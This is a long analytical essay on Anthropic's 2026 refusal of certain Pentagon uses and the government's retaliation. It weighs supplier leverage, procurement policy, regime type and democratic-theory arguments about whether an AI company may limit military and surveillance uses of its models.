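A state loses very little at first when a company withholds an update. The invented army from earlier would lose $50 million a month if a hosted model disappeared, or $300 million over six months. If the army keeps an installed copy and only misses the updates, its loss starts at zero and grows as other models improve. If the monthly loss rises steadily by $5 million each month, the total over six months is ½ × 6 × $30 million, or $90 million, and by then the army may have found another supplier.

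Buyers who fear a refusal should therefore want a copy of the model on their own computers, and developers who want to keep some control should prefer to host the model themselves.

#### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI insisted on hosting its models. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service in which OpenAI runs and updates the safety filters, and its security-cleared engineers work alongside the government's. OpenAI would not put models on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone, where they could control a weapon without a network connection. It also listed three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

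The contract permits "all lawful purposes", and its limits are looser than that list suggests. It bans using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the ban doesn't apply where none of these requires it. OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. The published text gives a date for the directive on testing weapons, but not for the policy on human control.

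The surveillance clause is stronger. On 2 March, after employees and the public objected, OpenAI announced additional wording that bars the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers, the practice Amodei had complained about. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for argument, but the department accepted a written limit close to one that Anthropic had just lost its contract for demanding. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

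OpenAI may have got this wording partly because the department had just excluded its only established classified supplier and needed another quickly. OpenAI also gave the department the "all lawful purposes" language that Hegseth wanted, and had not been arguing with him in the press.

OpenAI probably has more practical control than Anthropic had, because it can detect some breaches and end the contract if the government violates it. Michael worried that "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the middle of an operation. Any model could refuse mid-operation, but a supplier that runs and updates its own filters can cause a refusal much more easily than one that has handed over a fixed copy.

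### NSPM-11

Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, tries to reduce this kind of dependence. It blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gives the Department of War and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they can quickly take on the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". They may also adapt open-source models, or develop their own when commercial products are unsuitable. Having more suppliers should lower g, because the second-best model will usually be closer to the best, and approving them in advance should lower T.

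The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule covers capability, so a promise never to cut off the service would not be enough. Anthropic's installed models seem to have met this standard already, but an ordinary hosted service does not, because the provider can always stop it.

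OpenAI signed its agreement more than three months before the memorandum, and the two are difficult to reconcile. If OpenAI tightened a filter and the model began declining a military task, the department could call that a material modification. The government could avoid a conflict by approving updates in advance or running the servers itself, but OpenAI would then lose some of the control it had advertised.

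Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a developer could not avoid it by selling through Palantir. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as "operational imperatives", and must report each one to two of the president's advisers. The exceptions allow for the possibility that some models may be too useful to give up at once.

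Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, described all this as "manufacturing leverage". In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, he argued that the United States is a large customer for a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from", so it uses contracts and competition to gain influence over the companies that own it. Horowitz asked how the country would benefit from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology. The memorandum can make that loss less disruptive, but having three other suppliers does not help if the excluded company later builds something none of them can match.

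Buying from several vendors also works only if at least one will accept the disputed use. OpenAI wrote that several other leading developers generally shared its limits. If they all refused the same use, adding another of them would not help the Pentagon. But each would have a commercial reason to accept it, as OpenAI's deal on the day of Anthropic's exclusion suggests. An explicit agreement among competitors to refuse might also violate antitrust law.

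### Open-weight models as a fallback

If every leading company refused, a state could still download an open-weight model. In October, Epoch AI estimated that these models were six to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cybersecurity.

The US military is unlikely to run a Chinese model on its classified networks, which narrows its choice and may lengthen the lag. With a six-month lag, if every closed developer refused today, the Pentagon could download a model about as good as today's best by next summer, but would then need time to approve and install it. Replacing Claude with closed models that already existed took more than seven months, so approval and installation may affect T more than the lag does. If the Pentagon had already approved an open-weight model, it could switch almost immediately and accept somewhat worse performance for a while. It seems to be preparing for this,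 since Sankar said it was using open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

The closed models will also improve during those six months, so a state that relies on open weights stays behind. For such a state, g stays above zero but is at most the value of a lead of about six months. That value may be small for summarising reports, but it could be large in cyber operations, because the side with the better model may find a software flaw months before the other side can.

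Some developers also withhold their strongest models from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so open-weight models may lag further behind the very best. The lag could grow if Nvidia or the Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights. For now, open weights probably give the Chinese military more models to choose from than the American military has, because the Chinese military can use both Chinese and American models.

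### What the state can hold back

The state can harm a refusing company by withholding things it needs, and a military supplier needs quite a lot from the state.

An AI company needs security approvals to sell to the government. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, and Claude also received authorisation in June 2025 for the government's most sensitive unclassified cloud work. A company that loses such approvals loses access to the government market as well as its contract. The requirement also protects an established supplier for a time, because any replacement needs approval too. But officials control how quickly approvals are granted, and they sped them up once they wanted alternatives to Claude badly enough.

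A refusing company usually needs partners as well. Mathews (2026) described Palantir as the main channel through which the department used Claude. Palantir depends heavily on military contracts, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, soon told CNBC that its products would probably work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). An intermediary that can change models lowers T for the government and leaves the developer with little direct leverage over the customer. Cloud companies are a more serious vulnerability, because a ban like Hegseth's could make them choose between their military contracts and hosting the model.

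The state may also be able to press a developer by restricting its access to chips. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government could put its own orders for chips or computing time ahead of a developer's, although it does not appear to have done this to punish a refusal. It can more easily press foreign developers, who may need an American export licence to buy the best Nvidia chips. Chinese officials have comparable power over Chinese companies through service approvals.

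A licence to sell the model may matter most. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic lost sales around the world. A government can block a company's commercial sales and keep using its own installed copy, so it need not bear any g × T.

Penalties have some downside for the state, because a company that fears being penalized for disagreeing with the government has a reason not to become a supplier. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that the measures against Anthropic had left "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and that their members feared similar treatment.

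### Employees

Employees can make it harder for a company to agree to the state's terms. They were most successful at Google in 2018, when the Maven contract was tiny and the company was competing hard for researchers. Microsoft's staff also protested for months before the company withdrew services from an Israeli military unit, but a newspaper investigation seems to have been the immediate cause.

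At OpenAI, the objections helped produce the additional surveillance wording of 2 March. Five days later Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned, writing that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI kept the contract. In a brief filed in the Anthropic case, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

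Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so they have more bargaining power than most employees. Sankar put their number in the United States at roughly 2,000, presumably counting only those who work on the most advanced models. A company can usually ignore one resignation, but it could lose its position as a leading developer if a few dozen key researchers joined a competitor.

Employee pressure has limits. Google dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 after protests over its cloud contract with Israel, and Microsoft dismissed several protesters in 2025. Many engineers also support military work and may leave a company that turns it down. Employee pressure works best where the staff joined because of the restriction. Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and many of its researchers might have seen such a change as a reason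 to leave.

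## Does regime type explain who can refuse?

Google and Anthropic both refused the Pentagon and stayed in business. Pavel Durov refused Russia's security service and lost control of VKontakte within months. The obvious explanation is that the American companies were dealing with a limited government and Durov was not. Written out in full, the argument goes:

1. A limited government respects private property, freedom of contract and freedom of speech.
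2. Independent courts enforce those limits against the executive.
3. So a company under such a government can decline its terms and survive.
4. Authoritarian governments face no limits that a court will enforce against them.
5. So a company under an authoritarian government cannot decline and survive.

Both conclusions go further than the premises allow. Courts enforce the law as it stands, and they did not help Yahoo because Congress had passed a statute covering what the government wanted. A company can also win its case after its customers have left. In an authoritarian country, a company with no court to turn to depends on officials' restraint, which they sometimes show. For at least a year, Ant and Tencent withheld their credit data from a project backed by China's central bank. It would be safer to claim that a company that refuses can count on some protection under a limited government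 but not under an authoritarian one.

### An argument made mostly in protest

Most people who made this argument in 2026 were complaining that the United States had stopped living up to it. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic attacked private property. He imagined the military demanding Google's worldwide search data and threatening to designate Google a supply-chain risk if it objected. He saw no difference in principle between such a threat and what Hegseth had done. The government might pay for what it took, but the owner could neither set terms nor leave. Gizmodo reported that Ball also compared the designation to the business environment in China.

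Elizabeth Nolan Brown, in *Pentagon to Anthropic*, likewise called it a move one would expect from the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei told CBS News that disagreeing with the government was "the most American thing in the world". A Taiwanese writer known as Future Lin, quoted in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, thought the United States had attracted AI talent partly because founders there did not expect the government to repurpose their technology by force.

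These writers were describing a standard as much as a fact, because even if Hegseth's threats were un-American, the American system did not stop him from making them.

The other half of the argument, that Chinese companies cannot refuse, usually gets less scrutiny. A poster on a Taiwanese stock forum asked whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would dare tell the Chinese army what it could use his models for. The licence for DeepSeek's V3 model did briefly ban military use, but the army uses DeepSeek's models anyway, so such a ban probably has little effect, as the poster implied.

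American officials have long warned that Chinese law makes companies help the security services. According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, Chinese analysts responded to Anthropic's dispute with Washington by asking why anyone should trust American AI if Washington could compel access to it. The Atlantic Council noted that Beijing benefits from making American AI governance look chaotic, but thought the contradiction in the American position was real. The charge is somewhat overstated, because Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic but never did.

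ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* argues that no major democracy will accept private autonomy once AI affects the state's core interests. This claim seems too broad. Britain and Australia can compel technology companies to help them access data, but no democracy is publicly known to have forced a developer to hand over a model.

American limits on the state were also weakening before the dispute. Sandler's *State Capitalism in America* described how the departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy acquired stakes in companies during the first nine months of Trump's second term. Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism* compared this to China, where the line between the national interest and corporate balance sheets is fuzzy. Selling shares to the government by agreement is not a seizure, but it gives the government another way to press a company that refuses it, much as China's golden shares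 do.

### Why would a government keep its promises?

A company most needs limits on a government when officials badly want to break them. Economists' best-known account of why rulers might keep to such limits anyway is Douglass North and Barry Weingast's 1989 study of seventeenth-century England. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* summarises their argument. Before 1688 the Crown often manipulated or broke the terms of its loans, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. Charles I jailed men who refused him a forced loan. After the revolution of 1688–89, the king needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or loan terms. North and Weingast called the settlement "self-enforcing" because Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king who broke it and had committed to fund one who kept it.

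The government could borrow far more because it had given up the power to cheat its lenders. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest it paid on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the late 1730s. Historians disagree about how much of this the settlement caused. Gregory Clark found no change in returns on private assets around 1688, which suggests that ordinary property was already fairly safe. The new limits may have mattered mainly to people who dealt directly with the state.

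A military AI supplier is in a similar position to those lenders. Ball pointed out that the Trump administration reviewed and accepted Anthropic's two restrictions when it expanded the contract in July 2025, then demanded their removal. By North and Weingast's reasoning, other companies would respond by charging the government more, supplying it less, or withholding their best models.

OpenAI has said it could end its Pentagon contract if the government broke the terms. Kat Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, observed that this was OpenAI's only way to enforce them, and that Anthropic had assumed it was also free to leave. If the government punishes suppliers for leaving, the limits in its contracts are much weaker.

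The comparison with lenders is imperfect because the Crown's creditors relied on the Crown for repayment, while an AI company's investors expect most of their return from commercial customers. They can tolerate losing a military contract. They have much more to fear from Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, or from the export order in June, because both threatened sales to other customers.

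Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put less weight on formal agreements. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and each keeps the other in check. If the state is much stronger, it becomes despotic, and if it is too weak, people live with disorder or under the control of local customs and strongmen. A good constitution is not enough to protect liberty, because the state keeps gaining new abilities and citizens have to keep organising in response. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

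This would mean that an AI company's ability to refuse depends on allies as well as judges. Anthropic had many allies. More than 550 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter of support, according to ChinaTalk, and four senior senators wrote to both sides asking them to keep negotiating. But Duffy noticed that the large defence contractors, whom Hegseth had ordered to cut ties with Anthropic, said almost nothing in public.

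Acemoglu and Robinson's argument also gives some reason for pessimism. A government with very capable AI would need fewer analysts, officers and clerks, so it would depend less on people who might object. Companies could upset the balance too. An essay published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), which recommends these theorists as guides to AI and power, considers the possibility that either a company or a government becomes the dictator.

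### Four other explanations

Regime type is not the only thing that differed between the companies that kept refusing and those that gave in.

| Refusal | Did war prompt the demand? | Could the state get it elsewhere? | Secret? | Independent court? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord, 1944 | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | The navy took the plant |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | No | No | Yes | Yes, in closed proceedings | Yahoo complied |
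| Apple and the FBI, 2015–16 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Apple never wrote the software |
| Google and Maven, 2018 | No | Yes | No | Yes, but never needed | No penalty |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No, the demand came first | Yes, in about seven months | No | Yes | Exclusion, but Anthropic kept its restrictions |
| VKontakte, 2013–14 | No | Only from the company, under new owners | Until Durov published the order | No | Durov lost the company |
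| Ant and Tencent, 2019–21 | No | No | No | No | Ant began sharing data |

Seven cases are too few for statistics, and all of them became public, which most refusals probably never do. They are still enough to rule out any explanation based on a single factor.

#### War

War explains why the navy took over Lord's plant, but several governments pressed companies hard when they were not at war. Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Officials who knew the attack was coming may have been in more of a hurry, but they had made the demand months earlier.

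War had a clearer effect on the judges. The D.C. Circuit cited the war when it refused to suspend the designation in April. But Judge Lin had blocked the government's other measures less than two weeks earlier, during the same war. War seems to make some judges more cautious about overruling the military, though it doesn't seem to determine how they rule.

#### Substitution

How much a state minds a company's refusal depends a lot on how easily it can replace that company. The Pentagon let Google leave Maven quietly but threatened Anthropic, whose model was much harder to replace.

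But the threat was more than an attempt to keep Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argued that the existence of other AI companies undermines the claim that national security required Anthropic to give in. More than a week before the deadline, an official had told Axios that the department would make sure Anthropic "pay a price" for forcing its hand, which sounds like a warning to the next supplier.

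Substitution also makes China's case harder to interpret. The Chinese army has so many willing suppliers that it may seldom need to compel anyone, so the lack of public disputes there is weak evidence of how much power the state has over a company that did refuse.

#### Secrecy

Yahoo could challenge its order in court, but only in secret and without seeing all of the government's filings. In that respect it was closer to a company in an authoritarian country than Apple was in its dispute with the FBI. Secrecy is more a part of the regime-type explanation than a rival to it, because publicity is one of the protections a democracy is supposed to provide. Yahoo's case shows that a democracy can withhold that protection for one kind of order while keeping it for others.

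The June export order fell somewhere in between. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged it by whether affected people could know the rules, adjust to them in advance, and see clear legal authority for them. It found problems on all three counts and noted that the public learned of the order from Anthropic. But Anthropic could announce that the order existed, which Yahoo could not have done.

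#### Courts or elections?

Courts did more to protect Anthropic than elections did, though people who say "democracy" in this debate often mean elections. An elected president and his appointee imposed the penalties, and an unelected federal judge blocked most of them. V-Dem's scores for 2025 also show that fair elections are not enough to constrain a president, since Congress's checks weakened while elections held up.

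A company can also lose in an independent court, because the court may agree with the government. Bloomberg Government pointed out that Trump had appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit majority. This does not prove that they were favouring him, and a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who dissented. The majority doubted that judges should second-guess the secretary on supply risk, and many judges defer to the government on national security whoever is in office.

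Elections indirectly help companies refuse, because power changes hands. The political scientist Henry Farrell suggested in Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?* that Elon Musk and Palantir's Alex Karp might eventually suffer from the arbitrary power used against Anthropic. A future administration could use it against them. That gives even Anthropic's rivals a selfish reason to want limits on that power. Companies have much less of this incentive where the same party expects to rule indefinitely. The contractors' silence suggests that in the short run they were more afraid of the current administration than of the next.

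### India and Turkey

In recent years, V-Dem has classified both India and Turkey as electoral autocracies, countries that hold elections but put the opposition at a serious disadvantage. Foreign technology companies have refused both governments and gone to court, though over online content rather than military supply.

Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 after the site refused to remove articles about the Turkish state's role in Syria. In December 2019 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that the block violated freedom of expression, and the site returned the following month. In India, Twitter complied with a set of blocking orders in 2022 after a final warning, then sued. A year later a court in the state of Karnataka dismissed the case and fined the company 5 million rupees (about $60,000).

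V-Dem's regime label alone does not explain why Wikipedia did better than Twitter. Wikipedia won because one court was still willing to rule against the government on that issue. It could also wait nearly three years because it sells nothing in Turkey. A developer with Turkish customers might have given in long before the judgment.

### Would a democracy fall behind?

Pei-Shiue Hsieh, an analyst at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, argued that authoritarian states have an "asymmetric advantage" in military AI because ethical objections influence politicians and companies only in democracies. ChinaTalk quoted him comparing this to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the United States from having certain land-based missiles while China, which never joined, built them. Hsieh described a scenario in which Anthropic's resistance succeeds, the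 rest of Silicon Valley withdraws from defence work, and China gains an overwhelming lead in autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal (2026) similarly warned that companies that opt out of military AI leave it to foreign powers or domestic competitors.

The worry is reasonable, especially for someone living in Taiwan. But a company's refusal removes only one seller, unlike a treaty, which binds a whole government. If a domestic competitor such as OpenAI takes over Anthropic's work, the United States loses some time and perhaps some quality, but China gains very little.

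Hsieh's scenario depends on a chain reaction, but so far other companies have moved towards military work. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) noted how quickly OpenAI made a deal, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Google, which had started an earlier retreat from military AI, has returned to it. The US military also kept using Claude in the war with Iran while it prepared replacements.

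China also may not need compulsion to get military AI. Many Chinese suppliers bid for the work, and the army can use American open-weight models too. Hsieh also thought that politicians in non-democratic states were entirely free of ethical constraint, which may be too strong. According to ChinaTalk, the scholar Zhu Qichao asked in a 2025 article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, who would be responsible when an autonomous weapon failed. The party could decide to be cautious for its own reasons, though a Chinese company could hardly force it to.

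The objection is more persuasive when only one company has the capability. If a developer were months ahead of everyone else in finding software flaws and refused to help its government defend against an attack, the delay could do real damage. A democracy's legislature can still authorise compulsion, as Congress did in the 1940s, but it might act only after the damage was done.

#### Does protection from seizure pay for itself?

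Defenders of refusal reply that a country that leaves companies alone attracts the people and money that build the best models. Duffy called this America's "trust premium". Ball predicted that the designation would raise the cost of capital for AI companies and so lead to less computing infrastructure. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said that other governments might copy the threat and make their own demands of American companies.

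Ball gave no figures, and his prediction is hard to test. If investment in AI keeps growing because the technology is improving, he could still say that it would have grown faster without Hegseth. He conceded that if AI advances fast enough, customers may decide that American models are worth the political risk. The trade associations' warning is easier to check, at least for the largest developers. OpenAI, xAI and apparently Google have expanded their work for the Pentagon since the designation. Those examples would not reveal whether smaller companies had quietly decided not to bid.

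Project Syndicate's *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise* recalls that Americans in the 1980s feared Japan's engineers would overtake a country full of lawyers, and that the United States then outperformed Japan by a wide margin. This comparison is weak evidence about seizure because Japan also had independent courts and secure property rights.

China is a better test, and the result is mixed. Alibaba's shares lost more than two-thirds of their value in the two years after regulators stopped the share sale of its affiliate Ant, although lockdowns and slower growth must explain part of the fall. North and Weingast would have expected the intervention to scare investors. But even if fear of the state drove away money and talent, enough of both remained for Alibaba to build some of the world's most widely used open-weight models. Duffy reported that its Qwen family accounted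 for over 40% of new models that developers had adapted from existing ones.

The evidence doesn't support much confidence on either side. The United States has lost little military capability through refusals so far. Protecting companies from seizure plausibly has benefits, but nobody has measured them for AI, and they would probably appear over decades in where researchers live and where founders register their companies.

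### What a company gains from a limited government

An appeal can help a company even when it does not fully succeed. To defend the designation in court, the government had to produce its files, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "slim". It also had to make concessions about Claude's safety that Anthropic could show to worried customers. A Chinese developer facing the same accusation would probably never learn what was in the government's files.

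Publicity can win a company allies, and Chatham House noted that downloads of Claude rose at first. But publicity also angered officials. A company in a democracy can decide whether the support is worth the anger. Durov made the same choice in Russia, but only after he had sold his shares.

Limited government also makes retaliation riskier for officials, who have to defend it before judges and risk criticism from their usual allies, such as Ball, who had worked for Trump, and Cato and Brown, who usually side with business against regulators. None of this deterred Hegseth in February, but it may do more to deter an official who cares less about making an example of someone, or who has watched Anthropic's lawsuits drag on.

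Whether a company survives refusing a state depends heavily on its other customers. Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer because most of its business lay elsewhere, and the courts kept much of that business open to it. A start-up that sold only to the military would have the same constitutional rights but could go bankrupt before a court heard its case.

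## When is refusal praiseworthy, and when is it only a private decision?

A company may have the legal right to refuse a state and still be wrong to do so. Anthropic's refusal raises three separate ethical questions: whether the company was free to refuse, whether it was justified in refusing, and whether it deserved praise.

### Free, justified, praiseworthy

A company is free to refuse when nobody has the right to force it to supply or to punish it for declining. It is justified when its reasons are good enough, given what the refusal does to everyone affected. It deserves praise when the decision also reflects well on the people who made it.

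Suppose the founder of an AI company won't sell its flood-forecasting model to a county that once denied her planning permission. She is free to turn the county down, as any seller is, but a grudge doesn't justify leaving people without flood warnings. Now suppose she won't let the army steer missiles with the same model, because nobody has tested it for that and her insurer would cancel the company's policy. That decision is justified but not especially admirable, since almost any firm would make it.

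A refusal can also be justified when the law doesn't permit it. Russian law gave Pavel Durov no right to withhold the protest organisers' details from the FSB, but many people would still say he was right to do so.

Philosophers call a good act that goes beyond duty supererogatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* traces the word to the Latin for paying out more than is due, and the modern debate to J. O. Urmson's article "Saints and Heroes". One of Urmson's examples is a doctor who volunteers to work in a city struck by plague. Cowley's *Supererogation* defines a supererogatory act as one that other people praise someone for doing but don't blame someone for not doing.

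This matters for Anthropic because its supporters disagreed, perhaps without noticing, about whether they were praising it for doing its duty or for going beyond it. According to Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026), fourteen Catholic theologians and ethicists argued in a court brief supporting the company that it had tried to uphold "minimal standards of ethical conduct" and that its limits showed "caution, not defiance". If the standards are minimal, Anthropic only did its duty and a rival that sells without the limits does wrong, but if Anthropic went beyond its duty, the rival has done nothing wrong.

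We can praise Anthropic while accepting that it only did its duty. People admire a witness who testifies against a gang, although testifying is a duty, because most of us might not have dared. We can therefore praise an act for the risk or sacrifice it involved, as well as for how far it went beyond duty.

### The case against letting a company decide

In a democracy, the people who make military decisions can lose their jobs over them. Voters choose the president and Congress, the president can dismiss the secretary of war, and Congress can cut off funding. Voters have no such power over Dario Amodei. Thompson asked in Stratechery what should determine which uses are acceptable, if not laws passed by an elected Congress.

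Officials made the same point less politely. In the February post that Judge Lin reproduced in her ruling, Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Emil Michael, quoted in Lawfare, called the company's position "undemocratic" and said no company would dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". The D.C. Circuit majority also thought weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, although it was ruling on his legal powers, not the ethics of Anthropic's position.

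A contractual limit can also give a supplier more power over military policy than it seems to, if the supplier has a say in how the limit is interpreted. Palmer Luckey, quoted in Stratechery, asked who would decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive", and whether protecting an asset during an offensive operation is defence. Wiblin, who defends Anthropic, reported Luckey's point that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to decide who is a civilian.

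The objection is most persuasive when the politics are reversed. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a hypothetical president in 2029 whose supplier, xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. In *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagined Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off Starlink if the military fought a war that Congress had not authorised. Some people who cheered Anthropic would presumably be appalled by one of these scenarios. If executives may limit what an elected government lawfully does, the public has to accept those limits whoever the executives are.

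The political philosopher Thomas Christiano offers a deeper objection, which doesn't depend on officials being wise. Citizens disagree about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and none of them can prove the others wrong. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he argued that a democratic assembly gives each person an equal say in such decisions and so publicly treats them as equals. On this view, if Amodei's opinion of surveillance prevails over the law, he has more say than other citizens, which wrongs them even if his opinion is better than theirs.

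But in *The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano used the same principle to argue that a democracy has no legitimate authority to violate democratic and liberal rights. Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, explained that these include freedom of conscience, private pursuits and association. A majority may therefore decide what its army does, but it has a much weaker claim to make a particular engineer help.

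It is less clear how far this protection extends to a company. Anthropic is both an association of people, some of whom joined because of the limits it sets, and a very large business with outside investors. Its staff's consciences matter, but letting individuals opt out of a project could protect them without requiring the whole company to refuse.

### Is declining to sell a veto?

The most direct reply is that Anthropic declined to take part but did not stop the government from doing anything, since the government could buy from another company. Rozenshtein would not want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose the jet's missions, but still concluded that "neither side gets to conscript the other". The company may keep its limits and the government may find another vendor.

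Both sides accept more of this than their rhetoric suggests. Patel would probably have dropped Anthropic too if he had been secretary of war, because a military can't give a contractor a "kill switch" on technology it relies on. Joel Thayer, who wrote the only outside brief supporting the government, agreed in a statement from the America First Policy Institute that a company may decline the government's business. He objected to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

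The remaining disagreement is about what a supplier owes a customer that has come to depend on it. Thayer has a point, because the department needed months to replace Claude. But the department knew about the two limits when it came to rely on the model, and Anthropic offered to help with the changeover. A supplier that gives notice and helps with the changeover seems to have met most of its obligation.

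Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that military contracts are full of restrictions, such as a satellite company excluding certain countries or a manufacturer certifying a fighter jet only for certain conditions. He distinguished these technical limits from policy limits. "This jet is not certified above this altitude" is a warning about the product, while "you may not fly this jet above this altitude" is an instruction to the air force. Ball thought Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons resembled a technical one, since the company's complaint was that current models aren't reliable enough. But he thought the terms overall felt more like policy. In his view, the military probably should not agree to such terms, and companies should not try to set them.

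Even so, Ball applauded AI companies for caring about these limits. He thought Anthropic was free to ask for the terms and had good motives, but that a contract was probably the wrong place to set such limits. He also warned against assuming that democratic control of AI is the same as government control.

Wiblin made a related point with a YouGov/Economist poll, which found Americans nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll counts against the claim that the public wants Anthropic to submit. It doesn't answer Christiano, though, because he cares about who has a say in the decision, and answering a survey doesn't give people one.

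### When the law is older than the technology

An "any lawful use" clause protects people only as much as the law does. Thompson himself admitted to "tremendous discomfort" about AI surveillance, because many supposed safeguards were just the effort that surveillance used to take.

Patel estimated what that effort would cost. The United States has about 100 million surveillance cameras. At one frame every ten seconds, a model would process about 3.2 million frames per camera each year. At a thousand tokens (the small units of data that a model processes) per frame and ten cents per million tokens, that comes to about $315 per camera, or roughly $30 billion a year for all of them. Patel expects the price of a given level of capability to fall tenfold each year, which would reduce the annual cost to $300 million within two years. His estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the video and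 getting access to private cameras, so the true cost would be higher, but a large government could still afford it.

Patel also noted that Americans generally lose constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, an email provider or a phone company. (The Supreme Court made an exception for some phone location records in 2018.) Officials could therefore do much of this legally.

The government can also interpret a law in secret. The NSA relied on the Patriot Act of 2001 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on the theory that some of them might be relevant to a later investigation. A secret court approved the programme in 2006, Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013, and Congress ended it in 2015. A company that had accepted "any lawful use" in 2006 would have had no contractual ground for objecting. Astral Codex Ten went further, arguing that no reasonable person could expect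 the current department to obey even existing laws.

Thompson answered that new dangers call for new laws, and that asking an unelected executive to make up for missing laws leads towards despotism. The phone records programme supports both sides, because Congress did eventually act, as Thompson would hope, but only after nine years of surveillance. Until Congress acts, a company that declines to take part leaves it free to decide either way. A company that secretly trained its model to do surveillance badly would be harder to defend, because officials and voters would not know that the company had made a choice for them.

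### Guards who would not shoot

Patel argued more broadly that governments have often depended on people who might say no. East German border guards did not fire on the crowds in 1989. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. A government that replaces its guards and officers with obedient AI systems loses that check on its worst orders. Patel thought Anthropic's refusal "commendable" mainly because it helped establish a norm that mass surveillance is not something Americans do.

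The examples are good evidence that refusal can prevent disasters, but they are a poor guide to companies. A border guard controls one rifle, and many guards had to act separately to make the wall useless. When a developer decides what its model will refuse, it decides for every copy at once. If the military relied on three developers, the power to refuse would move from thousands of soldiers to three small groups of executives.

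Several developers with different limits are still better than one, and a government might welcome some of those limits. Wiblin suggested that a far-sighted defence secretary might accept contractual limits to bind a less scrupulous successor. An elected legislature could bind successors more durably, but a contract is quicker to sign.

### Whose judgement should prevail?

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate over people if following its directives would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than deciding for themselves would. On this view, a state can have authority over some matters and lack it over others. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff calls the cases where a state's laws don't morally bind people "authority gaps" and considers whether democracies have fewer of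 them.

By Raz's test, Anthropic should defer to the department on when to fire at an incoming missile, but not on whether Claude can reliably choose a target, where the company has expertise. It has no such expertise on domestic surveillance, so the argument for leaving that decision to voters is stronger.

Anthropic has a partial answer, which is that Congress had never considered whether officials should use AI to combine commercial records about the whole population, so there was no democratic decision to defer to.

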